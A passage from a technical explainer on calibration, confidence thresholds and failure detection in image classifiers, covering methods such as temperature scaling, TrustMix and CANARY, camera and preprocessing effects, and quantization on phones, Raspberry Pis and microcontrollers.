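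A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a classifier can get a perfect ECE while ignoring the picture. With 1,000 equally common labels, it could give each one a confidence of 0.1% and pick at random. It would be right 0.1% of the time, which matches its stated confidence.

### Temperature scaling

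Guo and colleagues compared several ways of correcting overconfident networks and found that the simplest, temperature scaling, worked best. It divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)]

To choose T, a programmer runs the network on labelled pictures that were not used in training and finds the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss. The network's weights stay the same. A T above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and lowers the confidence, and a T below 1 does the opposite. Halving the plate's logits with T = 2 lowers the network's confidence in "toilet seat" from 97.6% to 82%, just as halving the brightness did in the simplified network.

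The label is still "toilet seat", because dividing several numbers by the same positive number does not change their order. Temperature scaling therefore leaves accuracy unchanged.

Temperature scaling can change which of two pictures has the higher confidence. Suppose a classifier has three classes, and one picture's top logit leads the other two by 4 and 20, while another picture's leads both by 5. Their confidences are 98.2% and 98.7%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 changes these to 88.1% and 85.9%, so the first picture now ranks higher.

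The programmer normally fits T on clean, familiar pictures, and the same value may not suit other conditions. Suppose a network averages 90% confidence on clean photographs but is right 80% of the time, and the fitted T lowers its average confidence to 80%. On pictures of a dark kitchen, where its accuracy is 30%, the same T might lower its average confidence from 70% to 60%, which is still much too high. A larger T would correct this but make the network underconfident on the clean photographs.

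Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, propose making several copies of the labelled set, corrupting each to a different degree, and fitting a separate T to each copy. For each new batch of pictures, they use the T from the copy whose average confidence is closest to the batch's. In one example, the copies were pixelated and the new pictures had a rippling distortion, but the T from the closest copy still gave the smallest calibration error.

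A simpler version fits a single T to all the copies together, so it also works for one photograph at a time. It reportedly did about as well as the first version. Both versions rely on the assumption that corrupted pictures classified with similar confidence have similar accuracy. This assumption fails for pictures of unlisted objects, because the classifier's accuracy on them is zero whatever its confidence.

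### Growing corruption

Ovadia and colleagues tested how well calibrated several methods stayed as pictures got worse. They ran a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of computer-generated damage at five strengths, using the same collection of corruptions as ImageNet-C. As the damage increased, accuracy fell and calibration error generally rose.

Temperature scaling gave a low calibration error on mildly damaged pictures, but the error grew significantly as the damage got worse. Even so, temperature scaling was much better than leaving the network unadjusted. An ensemble, which averages the percentages from several networks trained from different random starting points, did best on badly damaged pictures. Dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off and averages the results, also tended to do better than temperature scaling.

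An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which lowers confidence when they disagree. If three networks assign a 97.6%, 10% and 20% chance that a plate is a toilet seat, the average is 42.5%. Networks are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar pictures, which are unlike anything in the training data. But if all three make the same mistake with 97.6% confidence, the average is also 97.6%.

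Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, and its accuracy and calibration on moderately and badly damaged pictures were no better, so the benefit of ensembles did not come simply from having more parameters. On CIFAR-10, adding networks helped up to an ensemble of 50, but five were enough for most of the gain. Five networks take about five times as much computation as one, which is a lot for a phone.

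The researchers also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits. When they rotated or shifted the digits, temperature scaling gave worse confidence percentages than nearly every method except leaving the network unadjusted. When they showed the networks letters instead of digits, most methods gave highly confident answers.

### Newer networks

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 networks from 16 families and found that the trend Guo and colleagues had reported, in which larger, more accurate networks were worse calibrated, had not continued. Some of the most accurate networks were also among the best calibrated, including vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which do not use the small sliding filters (convolutions) of a ResNet.

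Larger networks in a family usually had slightly higher calibration error than smaller ones on clean photographs, but they were better calibrated on altered photographs. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer lost calibration more slowly than the other families as ImageNet-C's corruptions got stronger, both with and without temperature scaling. For some of these networks, Minderer and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy a bigger practical problem than the loss of calibration.

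Training on more images does not explain the difference in calibration on clean photographs. Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. Those trained on more images were more accurate, but their calibration was not consistently better or worse. After temperature scaling, the smaller design had calibration errors of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. The researchers suspect that a network's design affects calibration more than the number of training images does.

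Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) report more recent measurements in *TrustMix*, including some for two networks that anyone can download with PyTorch's image library. They used half of the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs to fit each correction and tested on the other half, both clean and with a random ImageNet-C corruption at the highest strength. The table gives the ECE for these two networks and for two smaller ones that the researchers trained on CIFAR-100.

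| Network | Pictures | Untouched | Temperature scaling | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | Clean | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | Corrupted | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | Clean | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | Corrupted | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.069 |
| WideResNet (CIFAR-100) | Clean | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| WideResNet (CIFAR-100) | Corrupted | 0.288 | 0.225 | 0.192 |
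| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | Clean | 0.114 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | Corrupted | 0.332 | 0.185 | 0.173 |

The two downloaded networks were better calibrated on badly corrupted pictures than on clean ones. The ECE is an upper bound on the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the gap on corrupted pictures was at most 2.8 percentage points for the untouched ViT-B/16 and 4 points for the untouched ResNet-152. Their stated confidence therefore fell about as far as their accuracy. The CIFAR-100 networks were poorly calibrated on corrupted pictures, as earlier papers had warned, with calibration errors around 0.3, or 30 percentage points.

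Temperature scaling improved the calibration of the CIFAR-100 networks in both conditions, but made that of the downloaded networks much worse on corrupted photographs. The ECE does not show whether confidence was too high or too low. The most likely explanation is that the downloaded networks' confidence was below their accuracy on clean photographs, so fitting the temperature raised it. The same increase would then have made them overconfident on corrupted photographs. Testing temperature scaling on some corrupted photographs before using it would show whether it has this effect on a particular downloaded network.

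The third method, TrustMix, adjusts confidence according to how unfamiliar a picture looks. It measures how far the picture's features lie from the average training features (the Mahalanobis distance) and turns that distance into a trust weight between 0 and 1. It then blends the network's logits with the average logits for training pictures:

new logits = trust × network's logits + (1 − trust) × average logits

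If the plate gets a trust weight of 0.5 and the average logit for each label is 2, its logits of 6, 2 and 1 become 4, 2 and 1.5, and the confidence drops from 97.6% to 82%. (The full method also rescales the network's logits first. After blending, it shrinks the logits it treats as uncertain, which can even change the label.)

TrustMix can learn from clean pictures how quickly trust should fall with distance because some clean pictures are more unusual than others. Removing the most unusual ones from the fitting set usually hurt performance on unfamiliar data much more than removing the same number at random.

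The distance is a rough substitute for a model of which pictures occur, and using it clearly improved on temperature scaling. On corrupted pictures, however, the untouched ResNet-152 had a calibration error of 0.040, against 0.069 with TrustMix, which contradicts the paper's claim that TrustMix had the lowest or tied-lowest error on unfamiliar data in every case. TrustMix is still the better compromise for that network, because the untouched version had an error of 0.132 on clean pictures.

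### New breeds, ages and species

Corruption damages the picture, but a classifier can also receive a good picture of an unfamiliar kind of object on its list, like the groom in Pakistani dress that Abid tried. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem tested this by leaving some kinds out of training. They trained one network to tell cats from dogs using 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, then tested it on 5 other dog breeds and 3 other cat breeds. A second network sorted animals into mammals, birds, fish, and reptiles and amphibians, and they tested it on species left out of its training. A third network classified gender from photographs after training only on faces of people aged 18 to 59.

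Accuracy fell on unfamiliar pictures, and confidence did not fall enough to match. In the paper's examples, the networks mislabelled animals of new breeds with confidence that rounds to 100.0%. The gender classifier was 12 times as likely to be wrong with 99% confidence when the person's age was outside the training range.

Li and Hoiem measure such mistakes directly by calculating the error rate among answers with at least 99% confidence, which should be below 1% for a well-calibrated network. This helps because a few extreme errors barely affect the ECE. If 100 of 10,000 answers have 99% confidence but only half of those 100 are right, they add 0.0049 to the ECE.

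They explain the confident errors much as Dupont explained the chicken. They also cite earlier evidence that small changes to a picture affect a network's output less when the picture is close to the training data.

One of their remedies adds a check for unfamiliarity. It uses a novelty detector to set a different temperature for each picture:

T(x) = T₀ + T₁ × novelty(x)

If T₀ is 1 and T₁ is 2, a completely familiar picture keeps its original confidence, while one with the maximum novelty of 1 has its logits divided by 3. That division would lower the confidence for the plate from 97.6% to 69%. All the methods tested reduced overconfident errors, but the best overall was an ensemble of temperature-scaled networks, which has no explicit measure of novelty.

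To avoid running ten networks on each photograph, they also trained single networks to imitate the ensemble's percentages, in one version with extra unlabelled pictures. But ordinary temperature scaling did best among the fastest methods.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Many apps never show a percentage. They only need confidence to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so that a threshold can separate them. This property is called ranking, and it is different from calibration. A network that gives all its right answers 99% confidence and all its wrong ones 95% may be badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97% would remove every mistake. A network that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

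A risk-coverage curve shows how well the ranking works. Coverage is the share of pictures for which the app gives an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table gives an example with five pictures, starting with the most confident answer.

| Confidence of the next answer | Is it right? | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | Yes | 40% | 0% |
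| 90% | No | 60% | 33% |
| 70% | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | No | 100% | 40% |

The average risk over the five rows, which is the area under the curve, is 19.7%. It would have been 13% if both wrong answers had been ranked last. The difference of 6.7 percentage points is the risk added by the imperfect ranking, excluding the risk that would remain even with a perfect one.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, used the area under the risk-coverage curve to compare methods from four research fields that had mostly tested their methods separately. They prefer it to AUROC because some methods require retraining the classifier, which changes its mistakes. If retraining adds errors that are easy to spot, the method's AUROC could rise even though the classifier is worse, whereas the area under the risk-coverage curve also counts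 the added errors.

The researchers' test pictures included tissue slides, wildlife photographs, corrupted CIFAR pictures and objects outside the label list. Plain softmax confidence was the best method overall. The researchers say earlier testing hid this because many detectors had been shown only to recognise unfamiliar pictures, although their inventors said the purpose was to catch the classifier's mistakes.

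In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested newer networks on ImageNet and still found plain confidence hard to beat for separating right answers from wrong ones. The table gives its AUROC on this task. ImageNet-R consists of drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects from ImageNet's classes.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
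| Noise | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Blur | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Weather effects | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Digital damage, such as JPEG compression | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Corruption made the ranking only slightly worse. ImageNet-A was the exception, especially for ResNet-50, which did hardly better than guessing. This is partly because researchers kept pictures that were difficult for a ResNet-50.

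Even if the ranking stays the same, a fixed threshold can let through a larger share of wrong answers in bad conditions. Suppose the threshold accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. At 80% accuracy, it accepts 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones out of 100 pictures, so 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. If accuracy drops to 30% and the acceptance rates stay the same, it accepts 27 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so 44% of the accepted answers are wrong. An app with a fixed threshold therefore also needs the classifier's confidence to fall as pictures get worse.

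Measures of familiarity were much worse than confidence at finding mistakes. Averaged over the altered pictures, confidence separated ViT-B/16's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.42 and the distance to the nearest training pictures scored 0.49, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. How unusual a picture looks does not determine whether the classifier labels it correctly.

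Shin and Kim argue that these distances mostly repeat what confidence already reflects, which is how clearly the picture belongs to one class. Their method, CANARY, tries to use only the remaining information. It takes the features that feed the last layer and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most, leaving a residual. It then measures the distance from this residual to the hundredth-closest residual among correctly classified training pictures with the same predicted label.

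It then converts both the confidence and the distance into percentiles relative to correctly classified test photographs, where a high percentile means that the answer looks trustworthy. The final score is a weighted sum:

score = w × ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(distance percentile)

For example, suppose a picture's confidence is at the 50th percentile but its residual is unusual enough to be at the 2nd. Its combined score is the same as that of a picture at about the 43rd percentile on both measures if w = 0.95, or the 19th if w = 0.70. Shin and Kim used clean photographs to choose w, setting it to 0.95 for ResNet-50 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes.

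CANARY was tested on five networks with 77 sets of altered pictures each, for a total of 385 conditions. It matched or improved on plain confidence in 382 of them by the risk-coverage measure, and in 379 by AUROC. The losses were tiny, at most 0.0002 in AUROC. Most of the gains were small too. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4. One of the larger gains was for Swin-B on ImageNet-R, from 0.820 to 0.839.

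So checking familiarity helps a little when confidence remains the main guide. CANARY cannot detect a mistake if the picture's features look typical of the wrong class. Pearce and colleagues found the same kind of overlap with unlisted objects. CANARY also has to store features from the training pictures, about 0.6 GB for ViT-B/16.

### Separate checks for mistakes and unlisted objects

A phone app has to withhold its answer both when it mislabels a mug and when it is shown a plate, for which it has no label. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) suggests using two scores, each with its own threshold. One estimates whether the picture is of a familiar kind, and the other whether the label is likely to be right. The app answers only if the picture passes both thresholds.

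They measure the result with F1, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of listed objects that are accepted with the right label. Suppose an app receives 100 photographs of listed objects and 100 of unlisted ones. With a confidence threshold alone, it accepts 70 right answers, 5 wrong labels for listed objects and 25 unlisted objects. Both shares are 70%, so F1 is also 70%. If a second check removes 15 of the unlisted objects but also 3 right answers, F1 rises to 74%.

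One experiment compared ordinary training on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another. CutMix slightly raised accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to reject, but made confidence a worse guide to mistakes on familiar pictures. A developer who looked at only one of these two tests could make the wrong choice. Ordinary training did better on the combined measure.

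Adding a second score clearly helped when the unlisted pictures were very different from the training set. It helped only marginally when they were similar, which is also where detectors did worst in earlier tests. The reported F1 is the best over all possible pairs of thresholds. Since one threshold can always be set to accept everything, adding a second score can never lower that F1. Developers of a real app have to choose thresholds before they know the right answers, so they may gain less from a second score.

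### How common confident mistakes are

Small networks trained on one narrow kind of picture usually make confident mistakes when given something completely different, as when Ovadia and colleagues gave digit networks letters and Dupont gave one clothing. Confident mistakes are also normal in ImageNet-O, which was designed to produce them.

Highly confident mistakes are a minority of a standard ImageNet-1k classifier's mistakes. When Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50 gave wrong labels to unlisted objects, about one in 21 of those labels had more than 98% confidence. On damaged photographs of listed objects, good calibration keeps the number of confident mistakes low. For example, if a calibrated network is 40% accurate and gives 150 of 1,000 answers with at least 90% confidence, at most 15 of those 150 are wrong. The other 585 or more of its 600 mistakes have lower confidence. The two untouched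 networks in the TrustMix tests were close to calibrated, but the CIFAR-100 networks were not.

Results for new breeds, ages and species fall somewhere in between. Li and Hoiem found many more confident mistakes on these than on familiar kinds, though most mistakes may still not have been confident. Their cat-and-dog and gender classifiers also had only two labels, so even their least confident answers had a stated confidence of 50%.

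An app with a low confidence threshold, like the 38% in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests, will still accept many wrong answers given without especially high confidence. Wrong answers that pass such a threshold are much more common than wrong answers at 98% or 99% confidence.

### Confidence stated in words

Models that answer in sentences can also state their confidence as a percentage if the user asks, though this figure is only part of the text they write. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested these percentages in three models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They asked the models questions about photographs, then repeated the questions as they added increasing noise, blur or JPEG compression to the photographs.

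In one example, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear and gave its confidence as 95%. After the researchers added moderate noise, it said there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. In another example, Claude identified a bridge in Kyoto, but with enough blur it placed the same scene at Lake Como in Italy. Its stated confidence fell as the blur increased, but not by enough.

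On 36 fairly easy questions, every model's average stated confidence was higher than its accuracy, for every kind and strength of damage. Accuracy fell slightly as the pictures got worse, while confidence stayed fairly stable. The calibration error grew most with noise, and only a little with blur and compression. On 29 harder questions, it grew clearly with all three.

The models sometimes refused to answer when a picture was badly damaged. The researchers left these refusals out of the accuracy and confidence figures, since a refusal is neither right nor wrong. On the easy questions, GPT-4V refused blurred pictures far more often than the other two models and had the lowest calibration error, so refusing may have improved its calibration. However, the three models refused noisy pictures about equally often and still differed in calibration.

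The accuracy figures are imprecise because there were so few questions. If a model got 80% of 36 questions right, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently. For the models tested, though, high stated confidence was normal even when the answer was wrong. Borszukovszki and colleagues cite earlier work on text questions in which most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%. An app that relied on stated confidence to reject bad photographs would have accepted many of the wrong answers.

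## What changes on phones, single-board computers and microcontrollers

A classifier on a phone or a Raspberry Pi may give a wrong label for reasons that desktop tests leave out, and the user can't tell the reason from the label. The camera may record scenes differently from the cameras that took the training photographs, or the program may prepare the picture wrongly. Compressing the network to fit the device may have made it less accurate. The device may also lack the memory to run a check that would have caught the mistake.

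Errors that appear to come from a new device can come partly from how the software resizes its pictures. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes a network that was trained on hospital ultrasound pictures to measure the heads of unborn babies, then tested on pictures from a cheap handheld probe. When the program squeezed each picture into the required shape, the measurements were off by 49 mm on average. When it kept the proportions and padded the edges instead, the error on the same pictures was 17 mm. Anybody who had tried only the first method would have blamed the probe for all 49 mm. The probe did contribute, since a 6.9-fold gap between the devices remained even with the best preparation.

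### Different cameras, different labels

Brown, Nguyen and Raj (2024), in *Effect of Camera Choice on Image-Classification Inference*, photographed five drinking vessels with six webcams. They took 4,650 pictures, using five distances, three backgrounds and every suitable resolution each webcam offered. The lighting was good, and a person could easily recognise the vessel in every picture. They ran the pictures through the ResNet-18 that comes with PyTorch.

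The researchers checked how often matching pictures from two webcams got the same top label. ImageNet-1k has separate labels for "cup" and "coffee mug", and they did not decide which was right for each vessel. The table covers three webcams with similar angles of view, with 150 matching pictures for each background.

| Background | Pictures with the same top label, by pair of webcams |
|---|---|
| Plain | 81% to 86% |
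| A few other objects | 43% to 59% |
| Busy | 37% to 51% |

On the busy background, the network labelled one vessel "cup" in 58% of the pictures from an Angetube webcam and never "coffee mug". With a Microsoft webcam, it labelled the vessel "cup" in 2% of the pictures, "coffee mug" in 40% and something else in the rest. On the plain background, it labelled the vessel "cup" more than 90% of the time with either webcam. The camera mattered most when the network gave "cup" and "coffee mug" similar percentages, because a small difference in the picture could then change which label ranked first.

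Confusing "cup" with "coffee mug" is harmless, so these figures overstate the problem for most users. The angle of view, which ranged from 55 to 90 degrees across the six webcams, had a more predictable effect. At the same distance, a cup looks about half as wide through the widest lens as through the narrowest. The network recognised distant vessels less often, especially with the widest lens.

The researchers took only one picture for each combination, so their results don't show how often two pictures from the same webcam would get different labels. For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) photographed a water bottle twice within seconds, without touching the phone. MobileNetV2 labelled one picture "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

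The researchers' main experiment compared five phones, which photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on a computer screen in a curtained room. The same MobileNetV2 model classified each phone's photographs with an accuracy between 59% and 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the model labeled at least one phone's photograph correctly and at least one other phone's incorrectly. The researchers call this share the instability.

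Instability can be high even when accuracy is similar across phones. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60 of 100 scenes photographed with each of two phones. If it mislabels the same 40 scenes on both phones, the instability is zero, but if the mistakes don't overlap at all, it is 80%.

Cidon and colleagues then varied one stage at a time. The first row of the table is the complete comparison of phones.

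| What differed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Five phones | 59% to 64% | 14% to 17% |
| Three levels of JPEG compression | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| Four file formats | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.7% |
| Two programs for turning raw sensor data into a picture | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Five phones' processors and operating systems, given the same files | (not reported) | 0.6% |

The last figure probably came from how the phones unpacked JPEG files, because it dropped to zero when the researchers used PNG files instead. Most of the instability therefore arose before the network ran. The share due to each stage is less certain, because no phone gave full access to its own image processing and the researchers had to substitute Photoshop and another desktop program, ImageMagick.

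A confidence threshold would not sort out these disagreements well, because right and wrong answers on the unstable pictures had almost the same, usually low, confidence. Retraining worked better. A network retrained on Samsung photographs alone had an instability of 7.2% between a Samsung phone and an iPhone. Adding ten iPhone photographs of each kind of object, and a penalty for producing different features from the two phones' pictures, reduced this to 4.2%. But the network had only five kinds of object to learn.

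*Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), a more recent study of specialised classifiers, found that accuracy differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between two phones for 11 of 13 kinds of waste. It attributes the larger gaps for mango and potato peel to harder objects that happened to be photographed with one particular phone. These results are consistent with those of Cidon and colleagues, who also found similar accuracy across phones, even though predictions for individual pictures differed.

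### Wrong numbers without a warning

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. MobileNet takes values from −1 to 1, so the program must divide each stored value by 127.5 and subtract 1. The table shows the values the network receives if the program does this correctly, and if it makes one of three possible mistakes.

| Stored value | Correct | Divided by 255 only | Not converted | Divided by 255, then converted as well |
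|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 128 (mid-grey) | 0.004 | 0.502 | 128 | −0.996 |
| 255 (white) | 1 | 1 | 255 | −0.992 |

Suppose a unit in the first layer multiplies three colour values by 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 and adds a constant of 0.1. Stored values of 200, 100 and 50 should be converted to 0.569, −0.216 and −0.608, which give an output of 0.31. If the program skips the conversion, the output is 80 − 20 + 5 + 0.1 = 65.1. MobileNet V2 caps that at 6, and a unit with a large negative result outputs 0.

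The next layer therefore receives numbers in its usual range, but most of the fine differences between them are gone. The remaining layers work normally, and the program displays a label and a percentage with no error message. An unconverted black frame is especially misleading because it consists of zeros, as a correctly prepared mid-grey frame would.

The mistake in the last column makes every photograph almost completely black by the time it reaches the network. *Learning from waste* (2026) reports that the developers of a waste-sorting project in Ghana, which used MobileNetV2, made this kind of mistake by scaling the pixels twice. They found it by inspecting the prepared values and removed the extra step. The final version classified 88% of its test pictures correctly.

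*ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, including Warden, 2021) measured the damage from several such mistakes by testing common ImageNet classifiers on Pixel phones with one fault introduced at a time.

| Fault | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A different method of shrinking the picture | 1% to 3% |
| Red and blue swapped | 7% to 19% |
| Values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | Up to 20% |
| Picture turned by 90 degrees | 21% to 39% |

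The third fault, shown in the column "Divided by 255 only", is the milder one. It makes the picture look washed out, but the classifier still seems to work, so a developer may not notice the fault. The researchers did not measure the effect of values from 0 to 255. Rotating the picture did the most harm, and a phone app can easily do that by ignoring the phone's orientation.

Code that looks correct can still differ from the code used in training. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that different ways of unpacking and shrinking image files could change a ResNet-50's accuracy by 1% to 5%. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that common ways of making networks more robust, such as training on altered pictures, helped only a little with such differences.

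The ML-EXray tool is for finding such faults. It records the numbers at each stage on the phone and compares them with those from a program known to be correct. A hobbyist can do a simpler check by saving a picture on the device as a PNG file and running it through the original network on a desktop computer, with the documented preparation. If the desktop program gives the right label, the camera is not the cause. Comparing the numbers after preparation on the two machines then shows whether the fault is in the preparation or in the network's conversion for the device.

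### One weight in eight bits

Networks usually store each weight in 32 bits. Quantization to 8 bits leaves only 256 possible values, so it has to round. Suppose a layer's weights range from −0.8 to 1.2, and one of them is 0.34. The simplest method, which Qiu and colleagues describe, works like this:

1. Subtract the smallest weight: 0.34 − (−0.8) = 1.14.
2. Divide by the width of the range, which is 2: 0.57.
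3. Multiply by 255 and round: 145.35 becomes 145, which fits in 8 bits.
4. To recover the weight, reverse the steps: 145 / 255 × 2 − 0.8 = 0.337.

The error is about 0.003, and no weight in this layer can be off by more than about 0.004. But if a single weight is 19.2, the 256 values have to cover a width of 20. The same 0.34 then becomes 15, which converts back to 0.376, an error of more than 10%. Many tools avoid this by using a separate range for each group of weights.

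MobileNet V2 has 3.5 million parameters, so quantizing them from 32 bits to 8 shrinks the model from about 14 MB to 3.5 MB. A fully 8-bit network also rounds the numbers that pass between its layers. Their range depends on the picture, so the conversion tool estimates it from a small set of example pictures, and the network clips anything outside it. Including some dark and grainy pictures in that set therefore makes sense if the device will be used in poor light.

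### What compression costs

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared quantization with pruning, which sets many of a network's weights to zero. They trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet for each level of pruning, then compared the label these networks most often gave each picture with the label uncompressed networks most often gave it. The table gives some of their results for 50,000 test pictures.

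| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Pictures whose most common label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8 bits throughout | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| Half the weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of the weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Quantization to 8 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.22 percentage points. Its effect on individual classes was also smaller than the table suggests, because the test for a significant change gives a false alarm about one time in 20. About 50 of the 1,000 classes would therefore appear in the third column even if compression did nothing. Storing the weights in 16 bits barely changes them, but the networks' most common label still changed for 2,019 pictures. Most of the 2,093 changes at 8 bits may therefore reflect chance differences between groups of trained networks.

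Heavy pruning clearly did more harm, and it affected some pictures much more than others. The researchers asked 85 people to describe 1,230 pictures, about half of which were labelled differently after pruning. Of the pictures whose labels changed, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Those whose labels changed were also more likely to show several objects or to have a doubtful label. About 14% of both groups were blurred, low in contrast or otherwise spoiled. In separate tests on ImageNet-C, however, pruned networks were more sensitive to corruption than unpruned ones, and their sensitivity increased as more weights were removed.

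In more recent tests that included a Raspberry Pi 5, Shin (2026, *Is INT8 Portable?*) found that 8-bit quantization lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points, while changing how the program resized and cropped pictures lowered it by 1.07. A small loss of accuracy after compression may therefore come from how the pictures were prepared, which is worth checking first.

Shin also ran the same 8-bit ResNet-50 file on different processors. The Raspberry Pi and a desktop Intel processor gave the same label for 958 of 1,000 pictures. With the uncompressed 32-bit network, the labels matched for all 1,000. The 8-bit network's sums are exact whole numbers, but different processors' software rounds them differently when scaling them back to 8 bits. The changed labels included about as many corrections as new mistakes, so overall accuracy hardly changed. An 8-bit network tested only on a desktop computer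 could still label a particular picture differently on another device.

Quantization doesn't always make a network faster. On the Raspberry Pi 5, it cut the time per picture from 145 to 79 milliseconds. On an older processor, the Cortex-A53, it raised the time from 680 to 1,123 milliseconds, because that processor lacks an instruction for multiplying and adding 8-bit numbers efficiently.

The worst failures come from conversion faults. When Shin supplied an already quantized network to a Qualcomm accelerator, the chip did not apply the network's scaling numbers. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, but the software compiled and ran without an error. Quantizing with Qualcomm's own tool gave 73.5% accuracy. In 2021, Qiu and colleagues found similar faults in some 8-bit MobileNets, which gave invalid or constant output on a phone. They traced these to faulty software for particular kinds of layer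 and reported them to the developers. Testing the finished device on a few different objects would reveal a fault this severe.

Convolutional networks such as ResNets and MobileNets usually tolerate 8-bit storage when the software works, but transformers can be more fragile. In Shin's tests, a transformer-based object detector lost 43% of its accuracy score with one common quantization method.

Starting with a smaller network is another way to save space. Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *QUTE*, trained four sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted pictures. The largest was right on 25% of these pictures and had a calibration error of 0.43. The next largest was right on 27% and had an error of 0.25. If both errors came entirely from overconfidence, the two networks' average confidence was about 68% and 52%, respectively.

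The confidence of smaller networks did not reliably fall on degraded pictures, though. Fog lowered the average confidence of the second-smallest network by 24%, but random noise raised it slightly. Photographs taken in the dark are often noisy, so a confidence threshold on that network could fail to reject them.

### Room for safeguards

A confidence threshold needs less memory and computation than any other safeguard, just one stored number and one comparison. The next table estimates what other safeguards would add to an uncompressed MobileNet V2 with 1,000 labels. This network occupies about 14 MB, passes 1,280 features to its last layer and needs about 300 million multiplications per picture. The time estimates count only multiplications, so real timings would differ.

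| Safeguard | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Almost none | Almost none |
| Ensemble of five networks | 56 MB | Four times the network's own |
| Distance to the average features of each label | 12 MB | About 1% |
| Distance to every training picture's features | 6.6 GB | Five to six times the network's own |
| Gating model | One small network | That network's own time |

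Storing averages is practical on a phone or a Raspberry Pi, but storing a complete set of training features is not, unless they are compressed in some way. A developer can reduce the memory needed by storing features from only some of the training pictures.

A gate can save time. Suppose it takes 10 milliseconds and the main classifier takes 80. A rejected picture then takes 10 milliseconds and an accepted one takes 90. If the gate rejects nine out of ten pictures, the average is 18 milliseconds, compared with 80 without the gate.

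Microcontrollers have far less memory. Ghanathe and Wilton used two boards, one with 2 MB of storage and 512 KB of working memory, the other with 256 KB and 64 KB. Even an 8-bit MobileNet V2 is too big for the larger board's storage. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 KB, more than twice the smaller board's working memory. These boards therefore run narrow classifiers on tiny pictures, such as the 32 by 32 photographs of CIFAR-10.

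On the smaller board, an ensemble for CIFAR-10 was 1.9 KB too big to fit. An early-exit ensemble, which adds extra outputs partway through a single network and averages their answers, was 270 KB too big.

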